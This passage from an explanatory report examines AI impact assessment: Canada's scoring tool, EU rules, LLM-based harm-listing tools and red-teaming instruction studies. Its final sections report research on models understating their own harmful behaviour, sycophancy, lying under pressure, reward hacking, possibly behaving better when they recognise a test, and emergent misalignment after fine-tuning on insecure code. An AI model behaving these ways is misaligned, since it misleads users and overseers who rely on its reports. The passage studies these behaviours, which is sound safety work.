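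Signing is voluntary, and such codes have "limited legal effect" according to the 2026 regulation, but providers can rely on an adequate code to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. The AI Office has been able to enforce those obligations since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. Some requests concerned model safety, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release.

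The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It gives guidance on when to assess a system, who should be responsible, how to set scales and thresholds, and how to document, approve and review the result. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

| Instrument | Who uses it | How it treats severity and likelihood | Outside check | Status in October 2026 |
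|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments automating decisions | Weighted points and four impact levels | Peer review from level II | In force |
| Article 27 of the AI Act | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Description of specific risks, no scale | None compulsory; results go to an authority | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
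| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Signatories with the most capable models | Scenarios, then estimates of both | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary; the AI Office enforces the underlying law |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Any organisation | Scales that the organisation sets | Optional | Voluntary guidance |

The companion chatbot falls largely outside all four. Its developer makes no administrative decisions for Canada and belongs to none of the groups in Article 27. The code would be relevant only if the company had also built one of the most capable models, and even then social withdrawal is not among the four compulsory risks. In Europe the company would probably need a data protection assessment, since people tell such a chatbot about their health, but that assessment would focus more on their data than on their friendships. Following the international standard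 would be voluntary.

### Working through Canada's score

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The raw score is the risk points as a percentage of 169. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% of the raw score. A final score of up to 25% is level I, 26% to 50% is level II, 51% to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

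A system with 98 risk points has a raw score of 98 ÷ 169, or 58.0%. To earn the deduction, the department needs at least 62 points, because the threshold is 80% of 77, or 61.6.

| Mitigation points | Share of the 77 available | Final score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 79.2% | 58.0% | III (high impact) |
| 62 | 80.5% | 58.0% × 0.85 = 49.3% | II (moderate impact) |

One extra point, perhaps for an audit trail, therefore changes a system's rating from high impact to moderate impact, although it will make the same decisions about the same people. The effect is larger near the top of the scale, where a system with 149 of the 169 risk points, or 88%, can drop from level IV to level III.

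The level determines the type of peer review and how much humans must be involved in decisions, so a department can reduce its later duties by reporting measures it has already taken or planned. That may be reasonable if the measures work, but the department earns the points for having them, whether or not they work. Safeguards that the department adds later because its level requires them lower the level only if it completes a new assessment.

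The weights are also debatable. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, while questions about impact, including rights, health, economic interests and whether the decision is reversible, carry up to 52. A system that scored the maximum on every impact question and nothing elsewhere would get 52 of 169 points, or 31%, which is level II. A real system is unlikely to have that profile, but the example shows that a system can get a moderate total even with the highest possible impact score.

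Consultation accounts for 10 of the 77 mitigation points. The other measures are worth 67, and the full deduction requires only 62, so on points alone a department can earn it without consulting anyone. Staff are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns nothing, but on risk questions it makes a system look safer the less the department knows about it.

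The scale has also changed over time. An earlier version of the Treasury Board's tool had a maximum of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points, with the same 80% and 15% rule. On that scale, 98 points would have been 78%, or level IV. The questions were also different, so the same system would not have scored 98 on both versions. Because of these changes, nobody can compare scores across versions as if they measured harm. World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that followed the revisions, reports that the team in charge calls the tool a work in progress.

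The tool is meant to decide how much scrutiny a project gets, and a rough sorting can do that. A tool from Canada's immigration department scored 52 (IRCC, 2023) and was placed at level 2, which required the department to consult at least one outside expert or similar reviewer and publish the review or a plain-language summary. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system for managing a backlog of claims scored 30, was placed at level 1 and needed no peer review. Neither score estimates how many people the system would wrong. Such a points system would be safer if unknown answers raised the level, because a mistake would then lead to an extra review for the department rather than the loss of a safeguard for the public.

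### Who should carry it out

The developer has the best access to the system, including versions no outsider has seen, but it loses money if the assessment delays the launch. Reuel and colleagues gave developers' reporting low scores, which suggests that access alone doesn't produce a thorough account.

A deployer knows the setting in which the system is used. For example, a hospital that offers a chatbot to patients waiting for therapy can find out how long they wait and whether staff are using the chatbot as a reason to cancel appointments, which the company that trained the model cannot see. But the hospital depends on that company for information about the model, and it may have little expertise of its own. *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), found that many people who build, sell or use high-risk AI lack the knowledge to assess risks to rights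 systematically. Article 27 lets deployers rely on an existing assessment by the provider in similar cases. This saves work, but an organisation that copies the provider's text leaves out its own knowledge of the setting.

An outside body has less reason to reach a convenient answer if the developer can neither choose nor drop it. Canada's peer review only partly meets this condition. Projects at levels 2, 3 and 4 must undergo review, but under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department that commissions the review also selects the reviewers. Reviewers also need access to more than the finished document, because the document alone lets them check whether its reasoning is consistent but not discover harms the developer didn't test for.

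Affected people can recognise harms that specialists miss. A widow who uses the companion chatbot every evening may be able to explain why she stopped answering her sister, which nobody could learn from the logs of her conversations. She can't estimate how common her experience is, though, and a consultation that reaches only enthusiastic users will miss those who left. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which puts forward a participatory procedure, points out that the explanatory text of the AI Act suggests involving stakeholders. However, the list of required contents in Article 27 doesn't include this step. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions wants the Commission to hold a meaningful public consultation before writing the official questionnaire (ENNHRI, 2025).

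These strengths suit different parts of the work. For the companion chatbot, the developer could run the tests, users and their relatives could help decide which harms to test for, and an outside reviewer could check the results and the choice of tests. The reviewer's contract should let them publish an objection, because otherwise the developer can ignore it and release the chatbot anyway.

### Form-filling, and reviews that can hold up a project

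Critics fear that an assessment will become a form that the interested party fills in just to meet a legal requirement. Article 27 could allow this because, according to Agenda Digitale's *AI Act, perché la Fria diventa centrale per i diritti fondamentali*, the procedure is a self-assessment with no compulsory outside check. ECNL and the Danish Institute wrote their guide partly in response to the same concern. They wanted to turn the requirement into meaningful governance "rather than formal compliance exercises", according to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*.

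A small town council may do a better assessment with a good questionnaire than with a blank page. But some software already drafts rights assessments, and if software can produce a plausible answer to every question, a complete form no longer shows that anyone thought about the system. Cyber Security 360 also notes that departments may describe the same system inconsistently when each fills in its own paperwork. It recommends describing the system once and basing all the assessments on that description.

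Defenders of assessment reply that people take a review seriously when something they want depends on it. In a large AI grant programme at Stanford University, for example, researchers could not receive their money until they had completed the Ethics and Society Review. They first wrote a statement about the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines then commented, and the researchers could revise their plans in discussion with the panel.

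Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, evaluated the review's first year, which covered 41 proposals. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the involvement of diverse stakeholders, the possible misuse of well-meant research, and whether datasets represented the people concerned. Among researchers who answered the survey, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%), and all were willing to submit future projects to it (interval 87% to 100%).

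This is encouraging evidence that review can change plans, and the researchers' willingness to return suggests that they did not see it as pure bureaucracy. The evidence that the funding condition caused the changes is weaker. No comparison group received the same comments without the condition, so good advice alone may have been enough. The researchers also reported the influence themselves, and their grants depended on the process. About two in five did not report any influence on the design. The survey also did not measure whether the revised projects did less harm.

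The Stanford review took place before the research began, when plans were still easy to change, and the panel did not stand to profit from the projects it reviewed. A company would have to create these favourable conditions deliberately. A developer that has already announced the release of its companion chatbot will find it much harder to take advice. A company could come closer to the Stanford arrangement by bringing in the reviewer while the design is still open and making the launch budget depend on the reviewer's approval.

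## Listing possible harms with a language model

Someone has to list the possible harms before anyone can score them, and a team that has spent a year building a companion chatbot will mostly list the ones it already worries about. A language model can add a hundred more within minutes. Each item is a hypothesis that someone still has to check. Language models describe things that never happen as fluently as things that happen every day, so a convincing item isn't necessarily likely. The same applies to the stories that people rated for Barnett and colleagues.

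*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025; RAI stands for "responsible AI") reports that teams have many templates and checklists for impact assessment. Researchers have built several tools to provide examples of possible harms, which a blank form lacks.

### Crossing stakeholders with behaviours

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), from Microsoft and Harvard, describe the basic method in *AHA! Facilitating AI Impact Assessment by Generating Examples of Harms*. The assessor describes a deployment, such as a company screening job applicants with AI, and lists some stakeholders and problematic behaviours. GPT-3, an early large language model, then adds more stakeholders. The stakeholders form the rows of a grid and the behaviours form the columns.

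For each cell, GPT-3 writes a vignette, a short story in which that stakeholder encounters that behaviour. In one, the hiring system wrongly marks a qualified applicant's résumé as unsuitable. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, then complete the story with a harm, such as distress or a lost opportunity, and GPT-3 separately does the same. The story helps because people asked only what could go wrong tend to answer with a topic, such as "bias".

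The team tested only erroneous behaviours: wrong acceptances or wrong rejections, made once or repeatedly, and either severe or of unstated severity. These categories suit a system that accepts and rejects people, but they leave out behaviour that does harm without being an error, such as a companion chatbot drawing users away from their friends just by being pleasant company. The grid below adds a column for such behaviour. All its entries are invented.

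| Stakeholder | The chatbot once advises staying at home | It gives this advice every week | It works as intended and is pleasant company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed user | She misses a friend's birthday and feels ashamed | Her friends stop inviting her | She gives up her choir to spend the evening chatting |
| The user's sister | She cooks dinner for a guest who doesn't come | She takes the silence for anger and stops calling | She learns of a serious illness months late |
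| Counsellor | A client cancels one appointment | A client drops out of treatment | Her employer cites the chatbot's popularity when it cuts her post |

A grid of twenty stakeholders and eight behaviours would have 160 cells. The length of the list depends mainly on the size of the grid, so a list of 300 harms doesn't necessarily mean that the product is unusually dangerous.

Buçinca and colleagues examined 4,113 harms from five deployments, including hiring, loan applications and disease diagnosis. Different behaviours led to different types of harm, and the crowd and the model together produced more diverse examples than either did alone. In interviews, nine responsible-AI professionals said the tool had helped them find stakeholders and harms they believed they would otherwise have missed. They disagreed about whether to use it at the start or as a later check. They also noted that it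 may replace the work of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. For example, reading all 4,113 harms at two minutes each would take 137 hours.

The team did not publish its code or prompts, so Zhang, Skoric and Sileno built an open reconstruction called AFRIA (*Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*, 2024). It is meant to help organisations carry out the rights assessment that the EU's AI Act will require of some of them. AFRIA uses no crowd workers. For each harm, the language model can also draft the rights affected, possible countermeasures, and ratings of severity and likelihood.

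The researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo to fill 2,189 cells for the same five deployments, then sorted these into 4,580 harms. They counted a cell as meaningful only if the behaviour could plausibly lead to the consequence, the consequence was harmful, and it fell on the stakeholder in question. The results were broadly similar to those of the original tool, both by this measure and in the types of harm.

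Their rejected examples illustrate the errors to look for. In one, an employee who receives toxic emails is frustrated because the system fails to detect her own toxic language. The model has confused the sender with the recipient. In another, a consultant discovers that a hiring system accepts unqualified applicants. This scenario makes sense, but the poor hires are a problem for the employer, not the consultant.

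Impacts on rights were harder to generate. Zhang and colleagues had planned to generate about 4,000, but so many of the early ones were meaningless that they coded only 168. The model sometimes misnamed the right it described, for instance calling the right to health the right to life.

AFRIA's likelihood ratings need particular caution, because an assessor who copies one into the likelihood column is recording a guess. The prompt describes the harm and has the model choose between low, medium, high and very high. It includes no data on how often the harm occurs, so the model can draw only on what its training text contained about such events. A second prompt has the model rate its confidence in that choice, but adds no data either.

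### Starting from documented incidents

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) shows developers past AI failures while they write a prompt, the instructions that turn a general language model into a product. For example, a developer who types a prompt for a therapy chatbot sees a warning symbol. Clicking it opens a list of news articles from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. To select the articles, Farsight converts the prompt and each report into a series of numbers and finds the closest matches. A language model also suggests uses, stakeholders and harms, which the developer can edit and extend in a branching diagram.

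The researchers first held design sessions with ten people at Google. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms when writing prompts, but none of the other six did. In the later evaluation, 42 people who build AI prototypes became better at identifying a prompt's potential harms on their own after using Farsight. They also found it more useful and usable than existing resources, and paid more attention to end users and to harms beyond the immediate ones. The improvement in skill is stronger evidence that Farsight helps than the favorable ratings, although the study couldn't show whether the harms people learned to identify were the ones that would later occur.

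In the design sessions, participants gave generated use cases an average helpfulness rating of 4.1 and related incidents only 3.3. One reason may be that it takes some work to see how another product's failure bears on your own. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, try to do some of that work automatically. They collected 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products, and had GPT-4o describe each of them by the same eight features, including the type of technology, the field of application and the target users. RiskLens then calculates how relevant an incident is to a product:

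score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text · s + b)

Here each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature and 0 if they don't, and s measures how similar the two descriptions are. The β values are learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A shared type of technology adds 1.178 to the sum, while a shared way of interacting, such as text or voice, adds 0.489. If the other terms sum to 0, the score starts at 0.5. A shared technology alone raises it to 0.76, and a shared way of interacting alone raises it to 0.62. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, each with a generated scenario of how something similar could happen in the new product.

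To evaluate the ranking, the researchers had GPT-4o compare the incidents RiskLens picked with those picked by a simpler method based only on the similarity of the descriptions. GPT-4o preferred the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%), and in 128 of 150 (85.3%) for products from a later period, November 2024 to June 2026. For a digital wallet, RiskLens picked a privacy breach in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's conversations and account details, while the simpler method picked a dispute over the images used to train a picture generator.

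That example is convincing, but the percentages are less so. GPT-4o had also produced the 50,000 relevance ratings from which RiskLens learned its weights, so the ranking had been trained to match its judge's ratings. One of the researchers rated 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is reassuring but isn't an independent check. The team later added 13 features, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and the win rate rose to 91.4%. The judge's criteria changed at the same time to include similar considerations, so the increase doesn't show that the recommendations improved. None of the comparisons measured whether the products later had the failures.

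Tang and colleagues also had 21 people with AI experience draft a plan for assessing a product's risks, use RiskLens and then revise the plan. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the survey. The study had no control group, so a second hour of thinking about the product might have had the same effect. One participant said their first judgment had been "just like a gut feeling" and that the sources made the later one feel more defensible. An incident is good evidence that a failure can happen, but we can't use it to estimate how often, because nobody records the millions of uses in which nothing went wrong.

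Incident collections also miss whole kinds of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of cases in the AI Incident Database on a five-level scale. Its makers acknowledge that, because it rates individual incidents, it doesn't capture diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the loss of jobs. The gradual loss of a friendship is the same sort of harm, since nobody files an incident report when a user doesn't call a friend. A list drawn from incidents will probably give the developer of a companion chatbot many leaks and emergencies but little about users withdrawing from other people. The developer can find this gap by sorting the items by type of harm and looking for categories that are almost empty.

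### Learning harms from the news

News coverage is broader than a collection of incidents because journalists also report fears and slow changes. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, gathered 91,930 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023 by 266 news sites in 30 countries. About 19% mentioned negative impacts. GPT-3.5 extracted 37,689 pairs from these articles. Each pair has a neutral description of a technology and a harm that the article associated with it.

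The researchers used most of the pairs to fine-tune (further train) GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download. Given a description of a technology, the fine-tuned models would describe the kind of harm that journalists report. For comparison, GPT-4 and a version of Mistral-7B that follows instructions did the same task without this training. The researchers judged the results on coherence, granularity (level of detail), relevance to the technology, and plausibility.

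The fine-tuned Mistral-7B, though far smaller than GPT-4, was about as good on these four criteria and produced some categories of harm that GPT-4 left out. This was an encouraging result for organisations with little money, but it depended partly on the study's design. The researchers asked GPT-4 for a single negative impact in one sentence, which favoured the most obvious one. Asking for ten might have closed some of the gaps. The researchers also drew the categories from the same body of news they had used to fine-tune Mistral-7B, which gave that model an advantage.

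News coverage has gaps too. A short follow-up paper, *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024), sorted the reported harms into ten categories, including privacy, security and economic impacts. Alienation and loss of agency, which appear in academic lists of harms, were missing at the level of detail the paper examined, and therefore also from the fine-tuned models' output. Alienation is close to the main worry about the companion chatbot. The articles came from 30 countries, but 64% were from the United States and India.

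Allaham and colleagues then used GPT-4 and the fine-tuned Mistral-7B to list possible harms of their own research. GPT-4 listed the risk that communities would lose trust in governance that relied on AI, and Mistral-7B listed the risk that models would generate impacts "not grounded in reality". The researchers had thought of neither, so this is a fair example of how these tools can help people find harms they have missed.

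### Teams with and without AI help

All these tools serve one person at a time, whereas companies usually assess products in teams. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) studied groups of four to seven people in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, presented at the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. One of the two tasks was to assess a companion chatbot called Salieri.

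They began with five workshops in which 28 participants helped design the tool. An early version, running on GPT-4.1, showed its own ideas in pop-ups every five to seven minutes. Participants found these intrusive, and one called them "patronising". They preferred to ask for help when they wanted it and to get hints at first. They also wanted the tool to refine and group their ideas and to point to real incidents. The final version made these changes and kept each suggestion to 10 to 15 words.

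Another 54 people took part in ten evaluation workshops, half of them without the tool. Some teams used a Futures Wheel, which places the widespread use of a product in the centre and adds consequences in rings around it. Others used an empathy map, recording what one stakeholder sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. In the chatbot task, some teams worked on a blank canvas instead. In the second task, which concerned an AI system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating donor organs, teams used only the two structured methods. Five people from a pool of 90 who worked in law or AI engineering rated each benefit, risk and mitigation (a measure against a risk).

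| Average rating, or number of items | Chatbot, AI help | Chatbot, no AI | Kidney system, AI help | Kidney system, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, risks and mitigations listed | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |
| Plausibility of risks (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Probability of risks (1–7) | 4.83 | 4.40 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Severity of risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| How specific the risks are to this use (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
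| Effectiveness of mitigations (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.40 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

For the chatbot, teams with AI help listed 48% more items and did better on six of the eight quality measures, all except the two measures of creativity, uniqueness and novelty. For the kidney system, the only significant gains were in the uniqueness of the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations. Govers and colleagues report that the number of kidney items rose by 22%, but the counts in their results show a rise of 41%.

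Their explanation is that AI helps most when a team knows enough to judge and build on its suggestions. Most people can imagine talking to a companion chatbot, but few know how hospitals allocate kidneys. The raters weren't chosen for medical knowledge either, so they may have overlooked both good and bad ideas. The study also ran only ten workshops, with one team for each combination of task, method and AI help, so a single talkative team could have shifted the results.

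The probability ratings are estimates by people who read a description of each risk. AI help raised the average rating for the chatbot's risks from 4.40 to 4.83. The teams may have identified risks that were more likely to occur, or the tool may have helped them describe risks more persuasively, but the study can't show which.

AI help also made people less anxious about the chatbot and more comfortable using it or recommending it to a friend. On scales of 1 to 5, their anxiety averaged 1.77, compared with 2.47 in the other teams, and their comfort averaged 2.74, compared with 1.97. Some relief was reasonable, because they had listed more mitigations as well as more risks. But nobody had built those mitigations yet, so developers shouldn't take a team's lower anxiety as evidence that a product is safer.

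Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the tool. People tended to write more systemic and longer-term risks, while the tool's suggestions mostly concerned what the model itself could do. Teams usually turned to the tool when they ran out of ideas or time. One participant observed that people working under time pressure became "less critical of what the tool said".

The researchers therefore recommend that AI offer only hints during early ideation, and only when a team is stuck. For the companion chatbot, a hint might be "consider the people who live with the user" rather than a finished description of a neglected husband. They argue that a team learns to understand a product's consequences by working them out, and some participants feared that the AI's ideas would steer their own. Later, the AI can do more by grouping ideas, finding duplicates and pointing out neglected themes.

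### What the wording leaves out

Many generated items are too general to use. Govers and colleagues told their teams that "mental health" was too vague a risk for a developer to act on, whereas "sycophantic relationships with the companion" was specific enough. A quick way to find overly general items is to check whether they would also apply to an unrelated product. "Users may lose trust in the system" applies to tax software as well as to a companion chatbot, so it contains nothing specific to the chatbot.

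The instructions also affect which harms turn up. The best measurements of this effect come from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including length and whether they defined harm. The researchers then rewrote five real sets of instructions to cover three areas of risk at three levels of detail. An automated tester used the resulting 45 versions against five models in 22,500 attempts.

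For psychological harm, 20.7% of attempts succeeded when the instructions named only the general area. The rate was 16.0% when they named a narrower type of harm and 22.7% when they added a specific example of it. For harms to people's autonomy, more detail only lowered the rate, from 19.2% to 15.3%. Switching the area of risk changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as switching the model (1.31). The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they didn't, but this comparison is weaker because the instructions with definitions also differed in other ways. A single language model judged every attempt.

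Feffer and colleagues, who studied attempts to elicit bad outputs, conclude that such an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions didn't cover. Tools for listing possible harms are also sensitive to wording. AFRIA's rights drafts improved when the researchers told the model to leave out the rights of other stakeholders. If a harm is missing from a list, the developer should reword the request and run it again, preferably with another model, before concluding that the model can't find it.

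A newer model won't necessarily solve this. The studies of harm lists used GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models should make fewer mistakes like confusing the sender of an email with its recipient. But their answers still depend on the question they are given, and they can't learn from incidents that nobody reported.

### When stakeholders disagree

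People can agree on what a chatbot does and still disagree about whether it is a risk. Suppose the companion chatbot alerts an adult user's mother when the user sounds desperate. The mother may see this as a safeguard and the user as a betrayal. If the list has only a yes-or-no column for risk, whoever fills it in picks one of these views without recording the disagreement.

Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, use a language model to look for conflicts between stakeholders over an AI system's risks. They had GPT-4o name the stakeholders of three systems, such as surgeons, patients and family members for a system that decides who needs surgery. Their software then assessed the risks from each stakeholder's position, using six differently worded versions of the same description. It kept a risk for a stakeholder only if the risk appeared in every version that produced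 any risks. The researchers counted a conflict when a risk was on at least one stakeholder's list but missing from another's. They found conflicts over 20 of 30 risks for fraud detection, 14 of 25 for autonomous vehicles and 10 of 47 for medical diagnosis.

No surgeon or patient took part, so these figures describe what a language model produces when it is told whose position to consider. The strict rule can also create disagreement by itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that nine stakeholders hold the same view and the model names a given risk in 99% of versions, independently each time. The chance that the risk appears in all 54 versions is 0.99⁵⁴, or about 58%, so the method would report a conflict in about 42% of cases even though nobody disagreed. A looser rule, such as requiring a majority of versions, would largely avoid this. One stakeholder in the fraud case had no risks in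 any version, and the researchers dropped it from the analysis.

The explanations are more useful than the rates. For each risk, the software generates a rule that gives the reasons the risk matters to a stakeholder and the considerations against that view. One stakeholder might see no risk as long as a human reviews every decision, while another might still see one. A developer can follow up on that disagreement by asking real surgeons and patients how carefully anyone reviews the decisions.

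### From a raw list to hypotheses worth testing

A developer can reduce a few hundred items to a list it can work with in five steps.

1. **Collect.** The team writes its own list first, then adds items from a model, using several wordings, and from incident reports. It records where each item came from. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) contains a useful instruction for extracting harms from articles: the model must write one sentence per harm, stick to the text and make nothing up. This keeps documented harms apart from imagined ones.
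2. **Rewrite.** Each item becomes one sentence that states what the chatbot does, who is harmed and how. If nobody can complete the sentence, the item is too general and should go.
3. **Merge.** *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of company disclosures with 1,901 AI incidents, labels each harm by who suffers it, its type, and whether it arises in the model's capabilities, in human interaction or in society at large. Sorting by such labels brings duplicates together. The team should merge two items only if they also have the same cause, because different causes need different tests.
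4. **Discard.** The three questions that Zhang and colleagues used work well here: could the behaviour plausibly lead to the consequence, is the consequence harmful, and does it fall on the person named? The team keeps the rejected items with a reason, so that someone who knows the setting can object. The lack of a precedent is not a reason to discard an item, and neither is disagreement among stakeholders.
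5. **Rank.** The most severe and least reversible harms come first, and among equals, those that are cheapest to test. The likelihood column stays empty until there is evidence to put in it.

Here is how this might look for some invented items about the companion chatbot.

| Raw item | Decision | Reason or next step |
|---|---|---|
| "Users may become isolated" | Rewrite or discard | It doesn't mention anything the chatbot does |
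| "It tells a grieving user to skip a family dinner"; "It advises a distressed user to turn down an invitation" | Merge | The behaviour is the same, and reading replies can test for it |
| "A user gives up her choir because the chatbot is pleasant company" | Keep separate | The cause is different, and only following users over time would reveal it |
| "The user's sister is upset when the chatbot rejects her messages" | Discard | The sister doesn't send it any messages |
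| "A health service closes a helpline because so many people use the chatbot" | Keep, rank high | The harm would be severe and hard to reverse; ask the people who fund helplines |
| "It alerts a relative when an adult user sounds desperate" | Keep, mark as disputed | Ask users and relatives separately |

The number of times a harm appears in the list is a poor guide to how it should be ranked. If 40 of 300 items concern data leaks, the model's training text probably contained a lot about data leaks, but the count doesn't show how often this chatbot will leak data. The closed helpline might appear only once, and a team that ranked by frequency would put it near the bottom and never examine it.

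The team also has to decide when to stop generating items. It can reasonably stop when a new run with different wording adds almost nothing after merging. Even then, the team has exhausted only the models and sources it used, so an hour with three former users of an earlier chatbot may be more useful than another thousand items.

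## Asking a model about itself and letting it grade its own kind

Once the developer of the companion chatbot has a list of hypotheses, the quickest way to check one is to ask the candidate model a question such as "How often would you advise a distressed user to stay away from friends?" The answer can be wrong because the model usually has no access to a record of its own behaviour. The developer can also collect the model's replies to thousands of test prompts and have a related model grade them. The grader works from the actual replies but may still label them wrongly.

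### Testing what a model knows about itself

A correct self-report doesn't prove self-knowledge. A model might predict that it gives in to users more often on philosophy than on arithmetic, and be right only because most AI assistants do. In a September 2026 preprint, Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared self-reports with predictions that require no knowledge of the particular model.

For example, they evaluate sycophancy, here meaning giving way to a user who is wrong. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects. After each answer the user insists that a different option is correct, and the researchers record how often the model abandons a right answer. They then have the model predict this rate for each subject and calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of +1 would mean the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would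 mean the predictions don't help identify the subjects in which the model gives way more often. Finally, they ask the model to make the same predictions for "capable AI agents in general". If the model can draw on information specific to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better when the question is about itself.

The researchers did this for nine evaluations, which also covered discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's rules when a customer insists. They tested six small and mid-sized models, and tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

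| Source of the prediction | Information available | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Another model acting as analyst | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
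| The model, about itself | The exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 |
| The average behaviour of the other models | Their measured rates | +0.53 |

More information led to better predictions, but it helped at least as much when the question was about AI in general. The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, so the generic and personal questions work about equally well. Each model's item-by-item predictions also correlated almost as strongly with the behaviour of the other models in the study (+0.25) as with its own (+0.27). Models seem to predict their own behaviour from a reasonable general picture of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about such assistants.

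The figure of +0.53 suggests that a developer would learn more from measurements of other chatbots than from interviewing its own. This works only for behaviour that models share. The average of the other models predicted reward hacking (here, choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points) at +0.89, but violations of the airline's rules at −0.09. If the companion chatbot's developer has trained it to prolong conversations and other developers have not done the same with theirs, measurements of those other chatbots may be a poor guide to how this one treats lonely users.

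Self-reports did better when the researchers described two situations and asked the model in which one it would show the behaviour more. The correlation was +0.22, compared with +0.04 for a direct estimate. Choosing between situations doesn't require the model to state an unflattering rate. A developer could use such comparisons to decide which situations to test first, though even these answers may reflect knowledge of AI assistants in general.

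### Flattering answers and noisy measurements

Models also give more favourable answers when asked about "you" than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations in which a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. With the exact test items, the difference was 9 points. On knowledge questions, where a high score is good, naming the model raised its predictions. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned analyses, but its direction fits the finding from those analyses that self-reports understate harmful behaviour.

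Some models, such as Llama-3.3-70B, predicted that they would abandon 0% of their correct answers in every subject. Identical predictions don't rank the subjects, so the researchers counted the correlation as zero.

A low correlation can also result from noisy measurements. Suppose, for example, that a model abandons 10% of its correct answers in some subject. In a sample of 20 correct answers, it would abandon none about 12% of the time, and a perfect prediction of 10% would then look wrong. The researchers therefore estimated the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach for each model and evaluation. Even with the exact items, self-predictions typically reached only 27% of that maximum, so noise doesn't explain the poor result.

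The study left out 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation. In six, the measurements were too noisy, and in the other nine the model never misbehaved in any condition, so there was nothing to rank. The study therefore provides the least information about the best-behaved models, whose claims that they would never misbehave may be true. Those models may also have recognised the tests and behaved better because of it.

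The evidence comes from one preprint and nine public evaluations, none of them about companionship. The twelve entries cover only nine different models, and some correlations use as few as seven conditions. The frontier models' self-reports were no more accurate than those of the smaller models, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so some improvement can't be ruled out.

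### Models that describe a change in themselves

A model's reports about itself can contain real information when the model has changed drastically. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful on subjects unrelated to the training data, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The team then tried to repair the models by fine-tuning them on correct answers or secure code.

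At each stage, the researchers gave the model 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, collected ten replies to each and kept the worst. They also had the model rate itself on scales such as harmless to harmful, without showing it any examples of its behaviour. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and were close to zero before any fine-tuning.

| Training data | Harm after bad data | Self-rating after bad data | Harm after repair | Self-rating after repair |
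|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

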